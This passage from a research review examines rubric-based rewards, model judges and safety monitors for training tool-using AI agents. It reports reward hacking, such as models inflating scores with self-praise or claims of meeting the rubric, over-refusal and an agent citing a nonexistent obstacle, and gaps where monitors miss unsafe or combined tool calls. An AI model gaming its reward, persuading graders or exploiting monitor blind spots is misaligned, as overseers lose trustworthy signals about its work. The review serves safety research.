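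Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why the judges wrongly credited 53,447 items. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29%, it accepted something related but not specific enough. These proportions hardly changed during training or between judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many such errors.

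An agent can also score well on tool calls while skipping part of a required check. If an item requires checking both the recipients and the attachment, a judge might pass an agent that checks only the recipients. CM2's rule of one condition per item prevents this.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between judges' scores when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In a science run, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

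The stronger judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias can't explain why one score falls as the other rises. The problem was also visible in the answers, which late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. These satisfied items about structure but contained little information.

### Persuading the judge

*OPD Before RL* (2026) documents persuasion in written answers. During training with rubric rewards, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. At one late point in training, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between them. To measure the effect of the claims, the researchers searched for answers with phrases that asserted correctness and had a judge regrade them, requiring it to quote supporting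 text and give no credit for claims alone.

Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen3-4B with a flawed reward. It combined a normal judge's score with a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus at the expense of quality. They tested four features on two datasets, and reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

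Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. However, a model trained on another dataset scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard with the self-praise bonus than without it (10.5 against 8.5). Arena-Hard uses a model to compare answers, so a second judge can miss the problem or even reward self-praise too.

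Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. If this also holds for agents, a statement like "I have checked the recipients" could be easy to exploit, because at first it probably accompanies real checks. But with only six runs and an artificial bonus, the experiment can't show how often real judges have biases this strong.

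### What no item covers

A better judge doesn't correct for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The three leading models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

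The likely cause is that most rubric items reward an answer for containing something. In a sample of 12,956 items, these made up 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the judge to verify facts or check that something is absent made up 8.6%. Training raised the share of items that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first type but lowered it from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't train with a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

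Rubrics for agents could easily have the same imbalance, because it is simpler to list the calls an agent should make than all the files it should not open.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training more than halved the model's score on the physicians' criteria. Judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and another in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss, which is a reason to choose an independent judge from a different family.

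A trainer can detect some losses by checking the score on each dimension of the rubric as well as the total. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on some dimensions fell as the total rose. One of their remedies compares answers within each dimension, so that a dimension with many items can't dominate. Another uses general preference judgments to find dimensions that the rubric lacks. They report more stable training with the first and generally better answers with the second, in chat, science and medicine.

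### Penalising known tricks

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) inspected answers with abnormally high rewards from early training runs, grouped the recurring tricks and added a rubric against them to all later stages. One published filter checks for praise of the user's question ("This is a great question") or of the answer itself. An answer with either scores zero, whatever its other merits.

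Huang and colleagues report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training. They give no figures and no comparison with a run without it, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

A similar filter for agents could cancel the credit for any call that the agent describes as safe or verified, but this would punish some descriptions that are true and useful to the user. Ignoring the descriptions when scoring would be better. A filter also catches only tricks that someone has already found.

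### Criteria that separate the best attempts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most harm. Suppose the untrained model's answers have a true quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a flawed score reorders them on the same scale. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of answers with score $u$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the untrained model. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the average true quality is

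$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The exponential gives high scores far more weight than low ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01%. If the score reverses the order of the better half, average quality approaches 0.5 as $\beta$ shrinks, which is no better than before training, whereas if it reverses the worse half, average quality still approaches 1.

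In this model, the score depends only on true quality, so it can't represent a judge that scores two equally good answers differently because one contains self-praise. The model does explain why a rubric that was adequate at the start can fail later, when most attempts score highly.

As in the method of Rezaei and colleagues, the proposed remedy has a model turn differences between answers into new items, but here both answers are excellent. In one medical example, two answers tied until the model added an item requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

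| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won, so the HealthBench scores are more independent evidence. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. They also remained fairly inaccurate at comparing strong answers, where rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preference in 47.9% of pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

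For the feedback task, a trainer could compare two attempts that earned full marks. If only one had looked up the mailing list's members before sending the email, the trainer could add that check as a new item. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics, but before training begins.

### Changing which items count

Yang and colleagues leave the criteria unchanged but randomly omit 30% to 50% of them at each training step. The grader scores all attempts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't raise the score when that criterion is omitted, but an attempt that is better in many ways usually still scores higher.

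For the eight-billion-parameter model, omitting about half of the items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores barely changed, and scores still declined afterwards. In science, they fell 16.4 points from the peak, compared with 21.5 points without omission. Most settings had only one training run, but the benefit appeared in both subjects and, with at least one of the two omission rates, at all three model sizes.

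Randomly omitting items works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three items reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of omission, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Keeping or omitting them as a group raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the results further.

Agents' safety items should probably be exempt, just as they need protection from pruning. Yang and colleagues didn't test such an exemption.

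### Checking evidence instead of claims

Persuasion works only if the judge treats the agent's statements as evidence. An item can instead require that an earlier tool response listed the members of `list-07` and that all of them belong to the team. A program can compare the two lists, and nothing the agent writes in its reasoning would affect the result. The item about confirmation could require a reply from the user between the question and the `send_email` call.

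Yu and colleagues use programs to check exact values in answers about images. Their audits found that these checks, together with hiding the correct answer from the model that extracts the value, reduced the number of failed answers that wrongly got credit. But programs can still check the wrong thing. For example, one item template in *RUBAS* tests whether the agent called a required tool, and an agent could pass by making the call and ignoring the response.

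*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses judges that credit failed attempts because the agent describes them convincingly. It keeps the judge model fixed and repeatedly rewrites the rubric, using a small set of attempts whose outcomes are known. The method is for evaluating agents, so the paper doesn't show whether the rubric would stay reliable if it were used as a reward in training.

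A judge can also gather its own evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes ProRe, a system that checks the state of the live environment after an attempt. For the feedback task, this could mean opening the sent message to see who received it. According to the survey, ProRe made rewards more precise and agents more successful. Another system, SmartSnap, trains the agent to collect the evidence itself, which makes judging easier but lets the agent choose what the judge sees. A third, WebRL, trains its reward model on the agent's current attempts so that the model adapts as the agent's behaviour changes. The survey still describes keeping judges reliable during long training as an open problem.

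### Knowing when to stop

Independent judges and criteria revealed most of the failures above, but they remain independent only if they are not used in the reward. For the feedback task, a trainer could leave the item about `customers.csv` out of training and count how often the agent opens the file. Once that item affects the reward, the agent can learn to exploit it too.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. At each check, the model writes ten answers per question with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compare the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. This measure closely followed the scores from the three leading models, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of theirs. With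 the weak judge, it stopped improving midway through training while the training score was still rising.

With the strong judge, however, this measure kept improving to the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. So the measure can show when a model has stopped learning what the rubric asks for, but not when the rubric omits something important.

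## Do rubric rewards make tool use safer?

Most experiments so far measured whether trained agents completed their tasks, not whether they avoided harm along the way. The main exception is *RUBAS*, which trains agents with rubrics written for safety. Its agents became much safer on standard tests. But programs check almost all of its rubric items, and each attempt gets a single reward, so the results are stronger evidence for breaking safety down into items than for using a model to grade each call.

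### Four dimensions

*RUBAS* sorts its items into four dimensions. The last column gives invented items for the feedback task.

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible items |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Which tools the agent calls, how often and in what order | `write_file` comes before `send_email` |
| Arguments | The values it passes to them | `to` is not `all-customers`; `path` is not `customers.csv` |
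| Response | The final reply to the user | The reply contains no customer addresses |
| Helpfulness | Whether the agent did the task | `send_email` ran and reported success |

GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each training task by filling in templates. Some templates require or forbid a particular tool, limit the number of calls, or set a range for a numerical argument. Ordering rules require one call to come before another, which covers some of the harm that only a combination of calls can cause. The researchers discard any rubric that refers to nonexistent tool parameters.

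A program can check all but one of these items by comparing tool names, arguments and text. A small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, checks the remaining item, whether the final reply is a refusal, because keyword searches miss indirect refusals and mistake some clarifying questions for refusals.

The programs catch only the unsafe behavior that GPT-5.1 wrote checks for. An item that forbids `all-customers` would still allow an email to `list-07`, even if both lists had the same members. For the final reply, GPT-5.1's instructions allow it to forbid only text that would never appear in a safe reply, such as an exact command or a secret key with a fixed format. This avoids penalizing safe refusals that mention a dangerous topic, but a harmful reply in ordinary words could pass.

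### From items to a reward

Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the attempt meets item $j$ of dimension $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the item's weight. The score for the dimension runs from −1 to 1, and the rubric score is a weighted average over dimensions:

$$r_i = 2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}} - 1, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on the type of task. Harmful tasks would break a safety policy or cause real damage. Sensitive tasks are legitimate but risky if the agent makes a mistake, and benign tasks carry little risk.

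| Dimension | Weight in harmful tasks | Weight in sensitive tasks | Weight in benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

If an attempt fails a strict item, the whole dimension containing that item gets a penalty score, but the other dimensions keep their own scores. Suppose the feedback task counts as sensitive, the item about the recipient is strict, and the penalty score is −1. The table compares three attempts.

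| | Emails the team | Emails all customers | Sends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (2.5) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Arguments (2.0) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Response (1.5) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Helpfulness (2.5) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rubric score | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The agent that sends an internal document to every customer scores higher than the one that fails safely. With the weights for benign tasks, the gap is much larger, with scores of 0.78 and −0.33. The order would reverse only if the argument dimension had more weight than helpfulness, or if the strict item lowered the whole score.

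Besides penalizing empty reasoning, the reward gives −0.5 to any attempt that reaches the token limit before finishing, whatever the agent did. In a harmful task, an agent that fails everything on tool use and response but passes on arguments gets (−3.0 + 0.5 − 2.5)/6.0 = −0.83. If it made the same harmful call and then ran out of tokens, it would get −0.5, so the rule could encourage rambling after a harmful call.

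### How much safer did the agents become?

The training set has 2,353 tasks: 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. GPT-5.1 wrote them for 82 simulated environments with 805 tools. For most harmful or sensitive tasks, the model received a category of harm, such as financial loss, and a way for an agent to go wrong, such as giving an argument too broad a scope. The tasks are short, with requests for one to three actions. In most of the harmful tasks, the agent should refuse before calling any tool.

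The researchers trained three open models using GRPO, with eight attempts per task, and compared the rubric with two simpler rewards. The rule reward is 1 if the agent refuses and calls no tools in a harmful task, calls a tool in a benign task, or calls only tools from a safe list in a sensitive task. Otherwise it is 0. For the classifier reward, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B reads the user's request and the final reply and judges whether the reply is safe.

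Four benchmarks measured risk. Agent-SafetyBench covers ten kinds of failure, and AgentHarm uses openly malicious requests. The other two test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. InjecAgent hides them in tool responses, while the part of Agent Security Bench used here puts them in the user's prompt. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The risk figures are percentages, and lower is safer.

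| Reward | Agent-SafetyBench | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Agent Security Bench | Average risk | Function-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.1 | 5.5 | 52.9 | 91.3 | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Rule | 29.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| Classifier | 31.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 67.0 | 26.0 | 79.2 |
| *RUBAS* | 16.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 47.3 | 15.9 | 79.5 |

The rubric lowered average risk by 36.8 points. The rule, the simplest reward, lowered it by 28.5, more than three-quarters as much. The rubric's advantage comes almost entirely from Agent-SafetyBench and Agent Security Bench. Function-calling accuracy fell by 4.2 points with the rubric, slightly more than with the rule. The rubric also improved the agent's score on a test of whether it invents tools or results, from 33.6 before training to 61.6, compared with 53.5 for the rule.

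The gains were smaller on the other two models.

| Model | Risk before training | Rule | Classifier | *RUBAS* | Function-calling accuracy, before → after rubric training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 85.3 → 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | Broke down | Broke down | 28.2 | 68.4 → 71.0 |

On Qwen3-14B, the rubric beat the rule by only 1.6 points. On GLM-4.7-Flash, both simple rewards produced agents that repeated themselves or stopped calling tools, and this happened again with two more random seeds. The rubric avoided these failures and slightly improved function calling, but it didn't reduce risk on Agent Security Bench. A reward with more levels may be more useful for keeping training stable than for improving the safety of models that already train well.

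Part of the drop from the untrained models may come from familiarity with the tests, since 565 of the 805 tool names came from Agent-SafetyBench and another 112 from InjecAgent. However, the tools have new code, and GPT-5.1's training tasks use none of the benchmarks' requests. The comparison with the rule and the classifier is fairer because all three rewards used the same tasks.

The classifier is also a weak proxy for a model that grades tool calls, because it receives only the request and the final reply. If the agent sends a customer list to a stranger and then writes a polite confirmation, the classifier has little evidence of what happened. Its result doesn't show how well a judge would do with the whole trajectory and a checklist.

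The tests also do not show whether the agents became too cautious. About 85% of the training tasks are harmful, which could teach an agent to refuse anything that looks risky. Function-calling tests would not reveal this because they consist mostly of ordinary requests. AgentHarm has harmless counterparts to its malicious requests, but *RUBAS* reports only the harm score.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a phone agent to delete unnecessary files and apps. Agents trained by imitation, with the rule or with the classifier all deleted a banking app, while the rubric-trained agent took the safe course and asked the user which apps to remove. The researchers credit it with recognising the risk, but its reasoning never mentions one. Its stated reason was that it had no way to check the size of apps, but it had misunderstood the search tool, which did return their memory use.

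The results depended on the training method as well as the rubric. The researchers also used the rubric's scores to choose the best and worst of 12 attempts by Qwen3-8B and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Average risk fell only to 37.6%, and function-calling accuracy dropped to 60.7%. The DPO pairs stayed fixed during training, while GRPO samples new attempts as the agent changes.

### Which dimensions mattered?

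The researchers retrained Qwen3-8B four times, leaving out one dimension each time. Safety here is 100 minus average risk.

| Dimension left out | Safety | Change | Function-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | – | 79.5 |
| Response | 72.1 | −12.0 | Nearly unchanged |
| Tool use | 78.4 | −5.7 | Nearly unchanged |
| Arguments | 90.3 | +6.2 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | – | 77.4 |

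The most important dimension covers the final reply rather than the tool calls, and it contains the only item that a model judges. This makes sense because most tasks in the training set call for a refusal.

Leaving out the argument items made the agent safer by this measure, but less accurate at calling functions. The researchers suggest that the agent may only appear safer, because it gets less guidance on which arguments are appropriate. An agent that often gets arguments wrong may also fail to carry out attacks, and three of the four benchmarks count a failed attack as safety because they test whether the agent obeys malicious instructions. Those three don't test whether it picks the right recipients for a legitimate email, which an argument item for `send_email` would check.

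Chance could also explain the change of 6.2 points, which is surprisingly large given that arguments account for only 8% of the total weight in harmful tasks, and these make up most of the training set. Training runs for agent safety can vary a lot. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) repeated one run six times with identical settings. The agents refused between 75% and 94% of AgentHarm's harmful requests, and their harm scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average over four benchmarks should vary less, but *RUBAS* has only one run for each version.

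The same caution applies to the small safety advantage of fixed weights over weights chosen for each task. The researchers adopted fixed weights after seeing these results, which may make the main comparison look slightly more favorable than it should. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the 3.0-point advantage is a third of the total improvement.

### Do people agree with the rubrics?

To check GPT-5.1's rubrics, the researchers revised those for 200 tasks by hand and scored eight attempts per task with both versions. The scores, which range from −1 to 1, differed by 0.115 on average. The difference was smallest for harmful tasks (0.067) and largest for sensitive ones (0.186), where the right behaviour is hardest to define. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, so GPT-5.1's rubrics tended to be too lenient.

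Scores from two other leading models' rubrics differed slightly more from the scores under the human-revised rubrics, by 0.127 and 0.136. But GPT-5.1 had an advantage, because people had revised its drafts. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks five times, the scores from two versions differed by 0.120 on average, about as much as its scores differed from those under the human-revised rubrics.

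The researchers averaged the scores of the eight attempts at each task before comparing rubrics, so they measured agreement on how well the agent did on each task overall. GRPO uses only the differences between attempts at the same task, which this test doesn't measure. Two rubrics could agree closely on the average but rank the eight attempts in opposite orders.

### What rules alone can do

The rule reward in *RUBAS* adapts one from *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, in which Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) sort requests into benign, malicious and sensitive. The agent should act on a benign request at once and refuse a malicious one. For a sensitive request, it should ask for confirmation and obey the answer, which the simulated environment picks at random. *RUBAS* leaves out this confirmation step, so it tests a simpler method than the original.

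Most of the original reward consists of rules, but Sha and colleagues had to add a classifier that recognises refusals. At first, they penalised any response to a malicious request that contained the marker that opens a tool call, but agents still tried to call tools without writing the marker.

They also trained agents to warn the user when a tool's response contains malicious instructions. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model.

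| Version | Safe handling of risky requests (higher is safer) | InjecAgent attacks (lower is safer) | Function-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.9 | 12.4 | 95.5 |
| Prompt guard, no training | 91.5 | 0.1 | 59.3 |
| Trained on malicious requests | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68.5 |
| Trained on malicious requests and tool responses | 43.5 | 3.0 | 67.3 |

Training only against malicious requests made the agent more vulnerable to attacks through tools. Adding tool responses to the training fixed this but undid most of the gain on risky requests. A rubric that covers only one source of danger could plausibly also make an agent more vulnerable to others.

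Sha and colleagues conclude that safety and usefulness can improve together. Their own test of usefulness supports this, but the larger model lost 28 points on the public function-calling benchmark. A seven-billion-parameter model trained the same way lost only four points on that benchmark, but about 20 on a harder part of it. A large loss isn't inevitable, since the two Qwen models lost only three to four points with the simplified rule in *RUBAS*.

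### Letting a model judge safety

Agarwal and colleagues use a model to judge the safety of tool use, but without a rubric. Their method, MOSAIC, samples four attempts at a task. The judge compares two complete trajectories at a time and picks the safer and more appropriate one, or declares a tie. An attempt earns 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its score runs from 0 to 3. The reward also covers formatting and length. Agarwal and colleagues argue that choosing between two trajectories is easier than applying one absolute standard to very different tasks, and that it separates attempts that would otherwise get the same label.

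With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on AgentHarm fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and it refused 87% of harmful requests, up from 74%. Phi-4, another small open model, refused 43% of harmless requests before training. Training lowered this to 19%, but the model's harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and attacks hidden in tool responses succeeded 39% of the time, up from 28%. Training with a judge that rewards "safer and more appropriate" attempts can therefore make an agent less safe if its main fault is refusing too often.

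When the judge labelled each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate" instead, attacks hidden in tool responses succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the paired method. Most of the other safety differences were within the range of the repeated runs. The labelling judge had no checklist, so this doesn't show whether paired comparisons would beat one.

A model can also check each call before it runs. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a small model called TS-Guard to do this. It reads the user's request, the trajectory so far and the proposed call. After a short analysis, it gives three verdicts:

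- whether the request is harmful
- whether the call is connected to an attack by a third party
- whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe

Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard with GRPO on labelled tool calls. The reward is close to a three-item checklist for a single call, with a third deducted for each wrong verdict. They then tested TS-Guard on 7,188 other calls, counting controversial ones as unsafe.

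| Source of the calls | GPT-4o, accuracy | TS-Guard, accuracy | TS-Guard, unsafe calls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 75.2% | 84.8% | 97.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 65.8% | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| AgentDojo | 55.7% | 91.7% | 89.5% |

TS-Guard was most accurate on Agent Security Bench, which also supplied much of its training data, though from different domains. On AgentDojo, another test of prompt injection, GPT-4o flagged every unsafe call but also about 62% of the safe ones, compared with about 7% for TS-Guard. GPT-4o apparently flagged safe calls because an attack had appeared earlier in the trajectory. Used as a reward, such verdicts would penalize an agent for correctly ignoring the attack and continuing its task.

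Mou and colleagues gave the agent these verdicts as feedback before each call ran, so it could choose a different action. They did not use the verdicts to train agents. The next table shows the effect of this feedback on an agent based on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Feedback | Successful attacks through tool responses | User tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
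| Safety rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| Full analysis and all three verdicts | 7.0% | 58.1% | 95.5% |

The explanation and the two extra verdicts helped considerably. Feedback also worked better than stopping the agent. When the attack was in the user's prompt, the agent completed 30.0% of user tasks with full feedback, but only 4.0% when the system stopped it at the first sign of danger. Both approaches gave similar protection against attacks.

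These results suggest that a trained model can grade the safety of individual calls fairly well. They don't show that its grades would work as a reward, because the models that produced the test calls weren't trained against TS-Guard. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard misses about one in ten unsafe calls. An agent in training would be rewarded for the unsafe calls it misses and could learn to make more of them.

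None of the studies discussed here trained an agent using a model's separate safety verdict on each tool call. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) uses a judge to score safety and tool quality from 1 to 10 during training, but its tools are virtual steps in the model's reasoning, not calls to outside programs.

DRACO comes closest, because its judge identifies the steps responsible for each verdict. Its fixed rubric has one clear safety item, "Protects secret values", which bans printing passwords and access tokens. At the start of training, the agent passed this item less than 20% of the time. Gandhi and colleagues report that the early rise in the overall rubric score came from a few difficult items, mainly this one, and that step credit helped more clearly with this item than with any other.

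This is encouraging evidence that training on a model's verdicts can give an agent a safety habit. But the same judge produced both the reward and the pass rate, and the independent tests measured only whether the agent completed its tasks. An independent safety check would be easy to add. AppWorld's accounts are simulated, so a program with a list of the passwords could count how often the agent prints one.

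## Do per-action rubrics miss harm that appears only in combination?

They do if the judge grades each call without seeing the earlier ones. Reading `customers.csv` can be part of an ordinary task, and so can emailing a file to `list-07`. But if the agent copies customer records into the file and the list includes an outsider, the two calls together leak personal data. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) use almost the same feedback task to introduce this problem, which they call safety drift because each action looks safe but the sequence ends in a violation. An attacker can also spread a harmful goal over several plausible requests, and *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) concludes that judging steps in isolation is not enough.

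In the feedback task, the email call gives only the name of an attachment, `summary.txt`, so a judge can't tell from the call what the file contains or where the contents came from. If the email's full text were one of the arguments, a judge could spot the leak in that single call.

### Why separate scores can't penalise only the leak

Suppose the agent chooses whether to read the customer file and whether to send an email. Assume that any email sent after reading the file contains customer data. The trainer wants the scores to total 0 for the three harmless combinations and −1 for the leak. A judge that sees each choice alone can set only four scores: $r_1$ for reading, $r_0$ for not reading, $s_1$ for sending and $s_0$ for not sending.

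| Combination | Total score | Intended score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $r_0+s_0$ | 0 |
| Read only | $r_1+s_0$ | 0 |
| Send only | $r_0+s_1$ | 0 |
| Read, then send | $r_1+s_1$ | −1 |

The first three totals determine the fourth:

$$r_1+s_1=(r_1+s_0)+(r_0+s_1)-(r_0+s_0)=0+0-0=0$$

The leak therefore gets 0, whatever scores the judge assigns. Adding rubric items or using a more capable judge doesn't help, because each score would still depend on a single tool call.

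The trainer can make the leak score lowest by no longer scoring harmless actions at zero. If reading the file and sending the email each carry a penalty of 0.5, the leak scores −1, but an agent that does only one of them loses half a point without doing any harm. Since the feedback task requires an email, the trainer could instead put the whole penalty on reading the file. That would punish an agent that needs the file because the user asked which large accounts complained.

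Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove a general version of this result for rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions in each of two situations, which allows four strategies. Any reward that makes three of them optimal also makes the fourth optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the underlying rule that any strategy mixing the actions of optimal strategies must itself be optimal.

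Such goals aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable strategies in small environments, and nearly every setting they tried included some sets that no reward of this kind could express. These sets were more common when the acceptable strategies differed more from one another.

A judge can avoid this limit and still use a rubric to grade step by step if the description of the situation includes the relevant history. If the description records whether the agent has read customer data, the judge can give sending a score of 0 before the agent reads the file and −1 afterwards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a similar solution to another of the examples by Abel and colleagues, in which the agent must take a different action in each situation.

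### Does seeing earlier calls help?

Dhodapkar and Pishori compared a judge that saw only the current step with one that also saw the three most recent actions. Both versions used Claude Haiku to decide at each step whether the action was a violation. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 traces, or records of attempts, with an average of 8.3 steps. They used 285 traces to build their own monitor and the other 72 to test it. Of those 72, 38 contained a violation.

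Their own monitor tracks the accumulated state of the attempt:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed
- the most powerful type of tool it has used
- whether its actions can be undone

The first two values can rise but never fall. Twelve rules convert the three values into one of five risk levels. For example, reading sensitive data is a mild risk, but reading it and then using the network in a way that can't be undone is a violation. For each category of task, the monitor uses the training traces to estimate the probability that each risk level leads to a violation within a set number of steps. It raises an alarm when this probability is too high.

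| Method | Violations caught (of 38) | False alarms (of 34 safe traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 44.7% (17) | 55.9% (19) |
| Judge, one step | 52.6% (20) | 38.2% (13) |
| Judge, three steps of context | 57.9% (22) | 47.1% (16) |
| Accumulated state | 94.7% (36) | 11.8% (4) |

With three steps of context, the judge caught two more violations but raised three more false alarms. These differences are too small to show whether the context helped or hurt. Dhodapkar and Pishori think the context made the judge more likely to flag traces without making it better at telling safe ones from unsafe ones. GPT-4o showed a similar tendency to over-flag in tests by Mou and colleagues. A short window can also miss the relevant call, for example if the agent reads the customer file in step 2 and sends the email in step 8.

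The strong result for accumulated state comes from a comparison that favours it, because the monitor's rules also define what counts as a violation. Those rules don't cover the text of an email, so an agent that read customer records and then sent a summary without any personal data would still count as having leaked them. A judge that correctly approved that email would be marked wrong.

The monitor is also given each task's category, which is nearly enough on its own to predict whether a trace contains a violation. Violations occurred in 180 of the 200 traces from communication and data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the 157 from system administration and debugging. Flagging every trace in the first two categories, without reading any calls, would have caught 96.8% of all violations with an 11.7% false alarm rate, almost the same as the monitor's result. The experiment therefore provides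 little evidence that tracking accumulated state works better than giving a judge the full history.

The monitor raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, typically when the risk was still mild. An early alarm is useful for stopping an agent, but using it as a reward would penalise the agent for reading the file, even if the agent later handled the data properly.

### When does the risk first show?

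*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models time such alarms. It has 1,139 simulated trajectories, each marked at the earliest sign of risk and at the action that would lead to irreversible harm. In one example, the first sign is a message that certain files are critical assets. The harmful action comes later, when the agent bypasses a confirmation and deletes them in bulk. To count as well timed, an interruption must come at or after the first sign but before the harmful action, and must identify the right type of risk.

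GPT-4o did best of 16 models, interrupting at the right time in 40.74% of trajectories, compared with an average of 28%. Models rarely interrupted too late (0.4% on average), but they interrupted before any sign of risk in 47% of trajectories.

Particular words triggered some of the early interruptions. Sun and colleagues replaced terms such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones and left the events unchanged. Gemini-2.5-Pro had interrupted too early in 64% of trajectories, and the replacement moved 115 of its interruptions into the right period. QwQ-32B had interrupted too early almost as often, but only 27 of its interruptions improved. Smaller models also tended to miss dangers described without alarming words, such as an autoclave set to an unsafe temperature.

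A judge with these habits might mark down any call that mentions customers or payments. But in training, unlike in live monitoring, the environment is simulated, so nobody has to stop the harm in time. The judge can wait until the attempt is over, as it does in DRACO, and grade what happened.

### When the evidence gets lost

Waiting until the end gives the judge a longer record to search. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this makes harm hard to find. The evidence may be sparse, with a few telling steps among many ordinary ones. It may be delayed, so that an early action matters only much later. Or it may be compositional, meaning that the steps are harmful only in combination. A leak in a 40-step version of the feedback task could be all three.

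One way to handle a long record is to keep a summary and update it after each step. The summary has to leave things out before anyone knows what will matter. At step 2, "read the customer file" may seem minor. If the summary drops it, a judge that relies on the summary has no reason to question the email at step 40.

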